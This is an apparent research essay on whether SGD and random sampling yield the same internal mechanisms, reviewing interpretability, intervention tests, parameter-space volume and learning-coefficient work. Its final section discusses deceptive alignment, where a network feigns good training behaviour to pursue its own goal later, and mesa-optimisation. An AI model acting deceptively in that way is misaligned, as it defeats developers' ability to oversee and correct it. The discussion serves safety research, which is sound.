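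Changing one weight in the evolved network widened the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the same kind of change distorted the whole image. Varying the weights in random directions gave the same contrast, so it doesn't depend on treating single units as the meaningful parts. Networks with only ReLU units also developed patchy internals, and images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results to the skull.

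The evidence comes from only three pictures, and the researchers judged the internals mostly by eye. Training minimised the mean-square error on a grid of pixels, so the functions match closely on the grid but may differ between pixels.

A bigger limitation for the question about SGD is that the experiment compares gradient descent with evolution, not random sampling. The evolved network is sparse, and its layered version passes values unchanged through many layers, so many of its weights are exactly 0 or 1. Random sampling would very rarely produce weights close to this pattern. Randomly sampled networks that produce the skull might well be as patchy inside as the trained one, in which case SGD and random sampling would lead to similar mechanisms as well as the same output.

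The experiment shows that networks with the same architecture can produce the same image in two very different ways, and that the search procedure can affect which one results. Among the skull network's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Its networks had more units and connections than the originals, so the lack of a fixed target may matter more than whether the search uses evolution or gradients.

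### Changing the hidden layer of a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a hidden layer has in a case simple enough for exact mathematics. Their network has two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no activation function:

ŷ = W₂ W₁ x

As Zhao and colleagues describe, mixing the hidden units with an invertible matrix Q leaves the output unchanged if the output weights undo the mixing:

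(W₂ Q⁻¹)(Q W₁) = W₂ W₁

The hidden values change from W₁x to QW₁x. Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all pairs of weight matrices that solve a given task, including solutions that mixing the hidden values cannot reach.

The researchers compared hidden layers using the representational similarity matrix, which lists the overlap for every pair of inputs, meaning the sum of the products of their matching hidden values. Neuroscientists use the same matrix to compare brain recordings with models.

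Take a network that copies two numbers to its output. The table gives three versions of its hidden layer, all with the same function.

| Hidden layer | Hidden values for input (1, 0) | Hidden values for input (0, 1) | Overlap | Sum of squared hidden values and output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| rotated by 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 4 |
| sheared | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 6 |

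Rotation changes the hidden values but not their overlap, while shearing changes both. The sheared network's hidden layer represents the two inputs as similar, and its output weights then cancel the effect of that similarity.

With enough hidden units, a network's hidden values can vary almost without limit while its outputs stay the same. For a task that placed items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the items' hidden values form the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

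### When the function does constrain the hidden layer

Braun and colleagues then looked for a requirement that would link the hidden layer to the task. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to input noise does this, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for all three versions of the copying network.

Noise in the weights is different. If small random errors disturb W₁ and W₂, scaled to suit the size of the data and the number of outputs, the expected loss is

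(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where X holds the training inputs, P is their number and c is the same for every solution. The first two terms are the sums of squares of the hidden values and the output weights. In the copying network, they add up to 4 for the original and the rotated versions and 6 for the sheared one, so weight noise does more damage to the sheared version. Braun and colleagues proved that all the solutions with the lowest expected loss have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data. For these solutions, the task determines the hidden layer up to rotations and reflections.

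They found similar behaviour in networks with 1,024 hidden ReLU units trained on MNIST. In one experiment, they altered a trained network's weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. They also tested changes that preserve a network's function exactly, such as adding hidden units with no outgoing weights. Most of these changes made the networks more sensitive to weight noise.

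The analysis assumes no training method, so it does not show which solutions SGD reaches. But training may favour solutions that resist weight noise, since other work has found that gradient descent often finds solutions with small weights. Gaussian initialisation also gives small weights a higher probability density, so random sampling has a similar tendency. If both tendencies are strong enough, SGD and random sampling could produce similar hidden layers, even though networks that compute the same function need not have them.

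### Evidence that training converges

In interpretability research, the universality hypothesis is the idea that different networks learn the same internal features and algorithms. An early and thorough test is *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which examined small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to name the single reordering equivalent to doing both in turn. There are only 14,400 possible questions, and all networks that answer every one correctly give the same answers.

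Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use the following algorithm:

1. Turn each input, a and b, into a matrix, using a family of matrices in which multiplication matches the combining of reorderings.
2. Multiply the two matrices.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix for the reverse of c and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c is the right answer.

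Several families of matrices give at least part of the answer. The simplest for S5, the "sign" family, uses single numbers: +1 for a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. It rules out half of the 120 candidates but can't narrow them to one. The "standard" family uses 4 × 4 matrices and can identify the answer by itself.

In one S5 network, 119 hidden units used the standard family, 7 used the sign family, and 2 never fired. Removing the product of the standard matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Replacing the hidden units with the exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%. These interventions are much stronger evidence of the network's internal algorithm than a match between outputs.

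The researchers repeated the analysis on seven groups, with two architectures and four random starts for each combination, and found the same algorithm in every network. The matrix families each network used accounted for about 84% to 96% of the variation in hidden activations, depending on the group and the architecture.

The networks were less consistent in which families they used. Of 50 S5 networks that differed only in their random initialization, most used two families, usually sign and standard, but some used more. Three other families appeared less often, and one never did. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general algorithm (weak universality) but do not always learn the same features and circuits, as strong universality would require.

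Whether these networks converged on the same mechanism depends on whether the choice of matrices counts as part of it. They all multiply matrices and compare, but the matrices differ between networks. The six XOR solutions that Theiss and colleagues obtained vary in a similar way.

The group networks also kept training after they had fitted their training data, whereas Mingard and colleagues' main experiments stopped at the first pass through the data without errors. The group networks memorised the data early and learned the matrix algorithm much later. In one run, the standard family appeared only after about 50,000 passes. Stopping at the first pass without errors would have produced networks that memorise.

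### How far the evidence for convergence goes

Two recent surveys still treat universality as unproven. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that findings from small networks could carry over to large ones if universality were true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place it among the field's core hypotheses in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One problem they list with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features from a network's activations, is that the features change from one random seed to another.

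Methods for comparing hidden layers can also mislead. Linear predictivity, a common one, fits a linear formula to predict one network's hidden values from another's. Researchers often take a good fit to mean that the two networks process information similarly. Braun and colleagues tested this on linear networks whose functions they knew. They let the weights drift at random among perfect solutions, then compared hidden layers between networks computing the same function and between networks computing two different functions.

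One network's hidden layers predicted another's slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function, but the type of solution mattered more. Hidden layers that kept information irrelevant to the task predicted other hidden layers well even when the functions differed, because they contained more information to predict from. Hidden layers that kept only the information needed for the task predicted the richer ones poorly, even when the functions were identical. The prediction score is therefore weak evidence for or against a shared mechanism.

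Chughtai and colleagues relied on interventions instead of similarity scores, which makes their evidence for convergence stronger. But they tested the networks against only one proposed algorithm, and a different one might have fitted equally well.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the evidence identifies a single mechanism inside a given network. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The earlier cases involved several networks that compute the same function in different ways.

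Their first example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly. They looked for explanations in two ways.

The first method began with circuits, parts of the network that can do the task without the rest. The researchers ran every possible part by itself and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they listed every interpretation of its units as logic gates that matched the activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, more than 45,000 in total.

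A simple case makes this number less surprising. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four XOR inputs. It computes OR if outputs above 0.5 count as "on", and AND if only outputs above 1.5 do. The activations do not determine which threshold is right.

In the second method, the researchers started with an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for its intermediate quantities inside the network. They ran the network on one input, replaced some of its hidden values with those from a second input, and recorded the output. They then made the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and checked whether the two outputs agreed.

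For example, in the hand-built XOR network that uses Route A, replacing the AND unit's value on the input (+1, +1) with its value on (−1, −1) changes the network's answer from 0 to 1. The algorithm "OR but not AND" also gives 1 after this replacement, so the test supports it. The test rejects the claim that the AND unit represents "only x1 is true". That quantity is 0 on both inputs, so if the claim were true, the replacement should not change the answer.

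Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against the trained network and found perfect matches for both. They found 159 perfect matches in total, counting the different groups of units that could carry the intermediate quantities.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two to five units each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, a search found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

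These numbers overstate the problem for the question about SGD because they count each location of an algorithm separately, and the 159 matches involve only two algorithms. The circuit test is also lenient, since it shows that part of the network could do the task by itself, but not that the full network relies on that part. Even so, one network perfectly matched two different algorithms under an intervention-based test.

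Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because another explanation might need only one more unit. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to cover every part of the network or justify leaving a part out. They also consider accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if it isn't unique. That may be enough for an engineer, but a researcher who wants to count how often SGD produces each mechanism has to assign every network to a category.

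### What happens when any map is allowed

An interchange intervention needs a rule that connects the network's hidden values to the algorithm's quantities. Méloux and colleagues assigned each quantity to a group of units. Other researchers first transform the hidden values, usually by a rotation, because a network may spread one quantity over many units. In theory, any reversible transformation would work, however complicated.

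Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the test uninformative. If the transformation can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task under five conditions. The most important here is that each hidden layer keeps different inputs distinct. The others are that the number of possible inputs is countable, that every layer can produce every output, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network solves the task.

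The proof works because a hidden layer that keeps all inputs distinct contains enough information to calculate any quantity an algorithm might use. A sufficiently flexible transformation can calculate that quantity and store it in chosen coordinates. After that value is replaced, the reverse transformation can produce a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The transformation therefore performs the computation that the test is supposed to find in the network.

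Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. In one task, the input was two pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "yes" if both pairs matched or neither did. The researchers trained flexible transformations to match a small network to an algorithm that checks each pair separately. They reached more than 80% accuracy on interventions even when the network was untrained and had random weights.

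They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. Only the larger models they tested learned the task. Yet flexible transformations matched randomly initialised models of every size to the proposed algorithm with perfect accuracy. When the transformations were limited to rotations and reflections, the match improved along with the model's performance on the task and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

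The theorem guarantees that a suitable transformation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For one algorithm in the first task, even the flexible transformations stayed at about 50% accuracy. The researchers attributed this to the transformations being too small.

The condition about keeping inputs distinct also matters for the two XOR routes. Route A's hidden layer gives (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) the same hidden values, so no transformation can recover whether x1 or x2 was true. Suppose the network runs on (−1, −1) with hidden values taken from one of these two inputs. If only the "only x1" quantity is replaced, Route B's algorithm gives different answers for the two inputs, but Route A's network must give the same answer for both. The two routes therefore remain distinguishable even when any map is allowed. The same is true of the summing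 networks L and R, because each discards information that the other keeps.

Large trained networks may not offer such protection. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the architecture behind most language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct at initialisation. For networks that keep inputs distinct, the test provides evidence about mechanism only if researchers restrict the maps.

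### Criteria for the same mechanism

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka quote a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. It fits neural networks well but doesn't specify whether a part is a single unit, a direction across many units or something more complicated.

The table applies five possible criteria for having the same mechanism to pairs of networks with the same outputs on the inputs considered. The first three rows compare the copying network with a modified version, and the fourth compares it with a version that has an added idle hidden unit. In the last four columns, two networks have the same mechanism if we can find the same intermediate quantities in both by intervening, using the type of map named in the column.

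| Pair of networks | Similarity matrix | Single units | Rotations | Any invertible linear map | Any reversible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units reordered | same | same | same | same | same |
| Hidden values rotated by 45° | same | different | same | same | same |
| Hidden values sheared | different | different | different | same | same |
| Extra unit with no outgoing weights | different | same | same | same | same |
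| XOR by Route A and by Route B | different | different | different | different | different |

The similarity matrix is a poor criterion by itself because it changes when someone adds a unit that has no effect on the output, and few people would call that change a new mechanism.

Whether the original and sheared networks share a mechanism depends on whether the criterion allows only rotations or all linear maps. The sheared network's hidden values are x1 + x2 and x2, so for the input (2, 1) they are 3 and 1. Replacing the first with its value for the input (5, 3), which is 8, changes the output to (7, 1), whereas replacing only x1 should have given (5, 1). No rotation fixes this, but if a general linear map first undoes the shear, the replacement gives (5, 1).

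The case for linear maps is partly empirical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was known to use a quantity that it stores non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences did store information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that report non-linear encoding in other networks. A criterion limited to linear maps would miss such mechanisms, but one that allows any map would find them in any network.

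*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes networks that agree on observed outputs from the smaller group that also agree under intervention. It places the skull networks in the first group but not the second. The distinction is useful, but it takes the set of interventions as given. Kumar and colleagues changed weights, while Méloux and colleagues replaced activations, and two networks could agree under one kind of intervention but not the other.

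### Making the claim testable

Testing whether SGD and random sampling could agree on functions while differing on mechanisms requires a criterion for when two networks share a mechanism, and the choice of criterion can decide the result. If every parameter setting counts as its own mechanism, two samples of networks will never overlap, just as functions on all possible images would never repeat. If any reversible map between the networks' internal states is allowed, and the networks keep all inputs distinct, then networks with the same function count as having the same mechanism. Under that criterion, comparing mechanisms can't show a larger difference between SGD and random sampling than comparing function counts does.

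A useful criterion lies between these extremes. Before looking at the networks, researchers would have to specify the candidate algorithms, the permitted maps and interventions, and the accuracy that counts as a match. They could then apply the same test to networks trained by SGD and to random networks that fit the same data. None of the studies described here did this. Chughtai and colleagues came closest on the SGD side by counting how often each family of matrices appeared across 50 training runs, but they had no random networks for comparison.

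Comparing SGD networks with random networks does not require a unique explanation for each network. Suppose a test finds two algorithms in 90% of the SGD networks but only one of them in 90% of the random networks. The test would show that the two groups differ inside, even though it would not identify the algorithm that any single network uses. Equal pass rates would be weaker evidence that the groups are alike, because a different test might still separate them.

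Sutter and colleagues' results suggest using untrained networks that cannot do the task as a control for any such test. If those networks pass as often as the trained ones, the passing results come from the map, and the test can't be used to compare mechanisms.

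## Estimating the volume of a mechanism

Mingard and colleagues' explanation for why SGD matches the posterior doesn't depend on anything specific to functions, so it might also hold for mechanisms. If it does, SGD reaches each mechanism about as often as random sampling does, though we can't establish this from the function counts alone.

### The basin argument

The argument compares a function's volume with its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training usually ends at that function. The two can differ in size because a large region of good solutions may be hard to reach from most starting points. But Mingard and colleagues argue that if one function's volume is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, it should also have a larger basin. They offer this as a heuristic and would not expect it to hold for an arbitrary learning method.

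The regions don't have to be functions. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose give a formula for any two regions A and B of parameter space with low training loss:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

P(A) is the probability that training ends in A, and the density is that probability divided by the volume of A. Before training, the density term is zero because the networks still follow the initialisation distribution. SGD is more likely to end in the larger region as long as the volume term outweighs the density term.

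Let A and B be two mechanisms for the same function. The table shows the fraction of SGD runs ending at that function whose networks would use A.

| Volume of A relative to B | Training fills both equally densely | Training fills B 100 times as densely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 100,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.9999% |

A density ratio of 100 is not extreme, because the match on MNIST holds to within a factor of ten either way, and two labellings could therefore differ by that much. The ratio between two mechanisms could be larger.

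Mingard and colleagues set the same condition for functions, and use it to explain the poor match on partly random labels. The reply therefore holds only if the mechanisms of a single function differ in volume by several orders of magnitude, but the volumes of the two XOR routes differ by at most a factor of two.

Large differences in volume are plausible when one mechanism needs more of the network than another. As Fan and colleagues point out, a solution that is twice as wide along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. If one mechanism has to hold 30 more weights to within a tenth of their usual range, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 10^30. A modest bias in SGD could not offset that. The basin argument is therefore a good reason to expect SGD to avoid very wasteful mechanisms, but it can't settle the choice between mechanisms of similar size.

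### Measuring the volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate how much of parameter space lies around a trained network and gives similar outputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a trained network as the anchor and set a limit on how far another network's outputs may differ from its outputs. They measure the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two networks give identical output probabilities, and usually set the limit at 0.01.
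2. Pick a random direction in parameter space and search along it for the distance r at which the average difference reaches the limit.
3. Calculate the volume the region would have if it extended equally far in every direction. With n parameters, this is proportional to r^n. To get a probability under random initialisation, they weight each part of the line by the initialisation distribution.
4. Repeat this for many directions and average the results.

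Averaging over sampled directions gives the correct volume in theory, but in practice the estimate is almost always far too low. For example, an ellipse with half-widths of 10 and 0.1 has an area of about 3.14. At 45 degrees to its axes, the edge is only 0.14 from the center, and a circle of that radius has an area of 0.063, which is 50 times too small. Averaging over many directions corrects this in two dimensions. With a million parameters, however, a direction that reaches 1% further contributes about 10^4,321 times as much to the average, so nearly all the volume lies along rare directions that a sample almost never includes.

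To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and correct for the extra sampling. Adam's running record of squared gradients shows roughly which directions are flat. The chance that the method overestimates a volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so they treat every estimate as a lower bound and prefer the larger of two estimates.

The experiments covered a small digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, an image network with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. The estimated probability of drawing a network within the limit around Pythia 31M was one in 10^360,000,000. The volume shrank as Pythia trained. The experiments also included a "poisoned" version of the image network, trained with a penalty that pushed it to do badly on some held-out images. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, although its volume was larger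 for much of training. The difference also appeared when outputs were measured only on the clean training images, where the two networks behave alike, so volume can distinguish networks that a check on the training data can't.

Separating two mechanisms for one function would be harder, because the method defines the region by its outputs. For example, the summing networks L and R have the hidden pairs (x1 + x2, x3) and (x1, x2 + x3). Every network on the straight line between their weights also outputs the sum, including the midpoint, which has the hidden pair (x1 + x2/2, x2/2 + x3). The region around L therefore includes R, so its volume is not the volume of L's mechanism.

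The definition allows other measures of difference, so a researcher could also require networks to respond the same way to interventions. On the input (1, 2, 4), deleting the second hidden unit gives 3 in L, 2 in the halfway network and 1 in R. A limit on how much these results may differ would separate L from R, but the researcher would have to decide where L's mechanism ends.

The method also measures only the region around one network, while a mechanism's volume is the total over every region where it occurs. Fan and colleagues make a similar point about their own volume estimates. Training can favour a type of solution whose individual regions are small if it has enough of them.

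Imprecision may be the most serious problem. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the estimates from single directions vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, and it is unclear how accurate the final figures are. A 10^30-fold difference in volume between two mechanisms would settle the basin argument, but an estimate this rough could easily miss it.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed, offers a quantity that is easier to compare. It extends Bayesian statistics to models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted its central quantity to a single trained network. They ask how quickly the volume of near-optimal settings around a solution shrinks as the tolerated loss ε shrinks. In the simplest case,

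V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. In a model with d parameters whose loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is d/2. It is lower when some changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged.

Lau and colleagues give two examples, each with two parameters. For the loss w1² + w2², λ is 1, so reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 reduces the volume by the same factor. For the loss w1²w2⁴, λ is 1/4, so the same change in tolerance reduces the volume by only a factor of 10.

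The coefficient matters because it enters the free energy, which determines the posterior probability of a region. For n training examples and a solution with loss L,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

and the posterior probability of the region is proportional to e^(−F). Suppose two mechanisms have the same loss and their coefficients are 10 and 12. The loss terms cancel, and the posterior odds in favour of the first are n^(12 − 10). With n = 10,000, that is 10,000², or 10^8.

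*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses the same formula to compare algorithms with equal loss, but adds a term that depends on a whole number called the multiplicity. Changing the multiplicity by one changes the odds by a factor of log n, or about 9 in this example. Another term doesn't grow with n, but it isn't guaranteed to be small for 10,000 examples. Small differences in loss matter more, since the first mechanism would lose its advantage of 10^8 if its loss per example were higher by 0.0018.

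These odds grow with n, whereas the earlier result, that the posterior's split among the mechanisms of one function does not depend on the training set, used different conditions. Random sampling with a right-or-wrong test keeps every network that labels the examples correctly and counts them equally. The posterior in singular learning theory weights each setting of the weights by e^(−nL), so with 10,000 examples, a setting whose loss is 0.001 above the minimum counts e^(−10), or about 0.00005, as much as one at the minimum. A mechanism that tolerates small errors in its weights therefore loses less of its volume as n grows. The 10^8 figure applies to this posterior, and the split under a right-or-wrong test could be quite different.

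### Why flatness is a poor substitute

Researchers often use flatness, meaning how gently the loss curves around a solution, as a stand-in for volume because it takes less compute to measure. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Dinh and colleagues that shows why this can mislead. Scaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor preserves the network's function but can give several common measures of flatness almost any value.

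Consider a network with one ReLU unit that outputs a × b × x for positive x and is trained to output x. The loss is proportional to (ab − 1)². The steepest curvature is 4 at a = 1 and b = 1, and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both settings compute the same function in the same way. A comparison of the flatness of two mechanisms could therefore depend on which parameter setting training happened to produce for each one.

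The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both settings, because only one of the two directions at each changes the loss. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that smooth, invertible changes of variables do not change the coefficient. Ordinary volume has a different problem here, because the settings with ab between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip with infinite area. This is why Scherlis and Belrose weight settings by the initialisation distribution.

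The coefficient measures how quickly the volume shrinks but not how large it is, so two mechanisms could have the same coefficient and very different volumes.

### Estimating the coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing a trained network and measuring how much its loss rises. They start at the trained weights w* and run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the noisy variant of SGD, with an added pull back towards w*. The estimate is

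λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the sampled networks − loss at w*)

With n = 10,000, the multiplier is about 1,086. A coefficient of 10 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.0092, and a coefficient of 12 to a rise of 0.0111. Telling the two mechanisms apart therefore requires measuring a difference of about 0.002 in average loss, which is much easier than measuring a volume of one in 10^360,000,000.

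*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) noted that earlier evidence had not established whether estimates of the coefficient were accurate for large networks. The usual test is a deep linear network, because theory gives its true coefficient. Such a network has several layers but no activation functions. Lau and colleagues found their estimator accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on the same kind of network and found that those with adaptive step sizes, similar to Adam's, did best.

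Accuracy on linear networks doesn't guarantee accuracy on networks with ReLU units or attention, where nobody knows the true value. The two approaches to volume also give different results. As Scherlis and Belrose tightened their limit, the volume shrank at about the rate expected if the loss curved upwards in every direction (λ = d/2). Estimated learning coefficients are well below that. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the cause is their use of KL divergence instead of training loss, or the weighting by the initialisation distribution.

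### Can the coefficient tell mechanisms apart?

In theory, the posterior can prefer one algorithm to another even when their predictions are identical. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) studied Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer) that make random errors when reading their programs. Two programs that give the same answers can respond differently to these errors. If a program corrects errors as it runs, small faults in its code rarely change the output, which limits how large the program's coefficient can be. The proof is for noisy Turing machines, so it applies to neural networks only by analogy.

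Wang and Murfet tested the idea on small transformers trained to classify sequences of brackets, using training data that two algorithms could fit perfectly. Nested checks that every bracket closes properly, while Equal-Count only checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the coefficient of each solution, then changed the mix of examples to raise the coefficient of the one they didn't want. When they retrained, the proportion of networks using each algorithm shifted.

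This is the closest existing evidence that the coefficient influences which algorithm SGD finds. But the two algorithms compute different functions. For example, they give different answers on ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested. A test set containing such sequences would distinguish them without any measurement of mechanism. It is unclear whether the method would also work on two mechanisms that give the same output on every input.

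### The dispute over what the coefficient measures

Joar Skalse, who worked on the MNIST experiments, doubts that singular learning theory explains generalisation. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he describes a 15-parameter model that fits polynomials and argues that its lowest coefficient belongs to a needlessly complicated curve, so a low coefficient doesn't guarantee a simple function. The model satisfies the theory's assumptions but would generalise badly from little data.

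In the comments, Skalse called it a "type error" to say that a function has a low coefficient, because the same function can have a high or low one depending on the architecture. Daniel Murfet, co-author of the work on Turing machines, was not sure which curve in the polynomial example has the lower coefficient, but he agreed that models of the kind Skalse had in mind exist. He said the coefficient measures the complexity of representing a distribution with a particular model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the complexity of the distribution itself. Skalse replied that he knew this, and that his point was that such a measure can't by itself support conclusions about generalisation. Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data.

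Skalse's remark helps with the question about mechanism. The coefficient belongs to a point in a particular network's parameter space rather than to a function, so it can differ between mechanisms that compute the same function. It can also differ within one mechanism, for instance between points with and without idle units. With enough data, most of a mechanism's posterior probability comes from its points with the lowest coefficient, so a researcher would have to find those points to estimate that probability. The network that SGD reaches may not be one of them.

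### Does SGD follow these volumes?

Even exact volumes would describe only the posterior. Wang and Murfet assume that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, which they call a hypothesis supported by some evidence, including the experiments of Mingard and colleagues. That evidence concerns networks' labellings, not the mechanisms behind them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

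*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which SGD samples from a version of the posterior whose temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. The batches must be much smaller than the training set, and the gradient noise must change slowly as the parameters move. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that small random steps pull a network towards regions where its parameters can vary more freely, and that the pull becomes very strong close to them. But this result is for Langevin dynamics, not SGD, and the noise added in Langevin dynamics is equally strong in every direction.

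Scherlis and Belrose show how plain gradient descent departs from the posterior inside a single valley. Suppose the loss curves ten times as sharply in one direction as in another. The posterior is then about three times as wide in the gentle direction. Gradient descent shrinks the spread of networks exponentially in each direction, at a rate set by the curvature, so after a short run the networks can be 90 times as widely spread in the gentle direction. They therefore propose that volume predicts which valley training ends in, but not where in that valley it ends. L and R lie in the same valley, joined by a line of perfect solutions, so we can't use this proposal to predict how SGD divides its runs between them.

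Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though most of the training losses fell to almost zero. If the coefficient reflects mechanism, how often SGD arrives at each mechanism also depends on these settings.

One commenter on Skalse's post thought the difference between SGD and sampling was much more important than many people realise, and gave the example of modular addition, where networks sometimes memorise the answers although a general solution exists. Skalse replied that the posterior also assigns some probability to memorising, and asked whether networks memorise more often than the theory predicts. The same question applies to any pair of mechanisms, and answering it requires comparing how often a mechanism appears in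 trained networks with how often it appears in samples from the posterior.

It is hard to estimate how often a mechanism appears in a large network's posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ran long Monte Carlo chains, which move through parameter space and should eventually visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The networks' predictions matched better across chains than their weights did. Some differences in weights are harmless, because two chains may have reached the same network with its units in a different order. But each chain could also be stuck among a few mechanisms that make similar predictions, so matching predictions are not enough to show that a chain has sampled mechanisms in the right proportions.

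### The missing experiment

A tiny network avoids this difficulty, because random sampling works on it directly. XOR with inputs of 0 and 1 is a convenient start. Its two routes are known, symmetry doesn't force an equal split, and about one random threshold network in 2,000 solves it. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Replace the threshold units with steep but smooth ones, so that SGD has gradients to follow.
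2. Draw about 20 million random parameter settings and keep those that answer all four inputs correctly. If the smooth units behave like threshold units, this leaves about 10,000 networks.
3. Train networks with SGD, starting from the same initialisation distribution, until 10,000 of them answer correctly.
4. Classify every network with the same intervention. Run it on "both true" and replace its hidden values, one unit at a time, with those from "both false". In Route A, one of the replacements changes the answer. In Route B, neither does, because the two inputs have the same hidden values.
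5. Compare the share of each route among the random networks and the trained ones.

With 10,000 networks in each group, chance would move a share of 33% by only about half a percentage point, so a difference of two or three points would be real. Some networks with smooth units may fit neither route, so the researchers would need to decide how to handle these before looking at the results.

This version would test the basin argument only where it is weakest, because the mechanisms have similar volumes. Researchers could extend it by changing the input coding, the spread of the initial weights or the number of hidden units, so that one mechanism becomes 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as common as the other among random networks. Even at the largest ratio, the rarer mechanism would turn up about ten times in 10,000 fitting networks. If the basin argument holds for mechanisms, SGD should favor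 the more common one more and more reliably as the ratio grows. If SGD still often chose a mechanism that is 1,000 times rarer, the argument would fail for that task.

The network with seven true-or-false inputs would be a natural one to study next. Different functions can fit its training data, so researchers could measure agreement on functions and on mechanisms in the same networks.

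## What the results support in arguments about deceptive AI

Joar Skalse presented the MNIST work to AI safety researchers because he thought it would help them predict how networks behave in new situations. He was interested in inductive bias, a training method's tendency to produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. He linked inductive bias to risks including mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to reach a goal, perhaps not the one its developers intended.

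A deceptively aligned network has a goal of its own and performs well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. A network that shares its developers' goal would perform equally well, so developers can't tell the two apart from their behaviour in training. Which of the two networks training produces depends on inductive bias. If SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior, it might be possible to calculate how likely each one is.

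### Hubinger's argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers two views of training. With high path dependence, the result depends on the order in which a network learns things. With low path dependence, similar training runs all reach much the same simple solution. He cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after further training on the same data as evidence for high path dependence. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, and cites the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence for it.

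He describes that work as comparing how often "a particular final set of weights" results from gradient descent and from random sampling, but the experiments compared labellings, not weights. He then says that a Gaussian prior on the weights, and the way it maps into function space, mostly explains inductive bias, which is closer to what the experiments measured.

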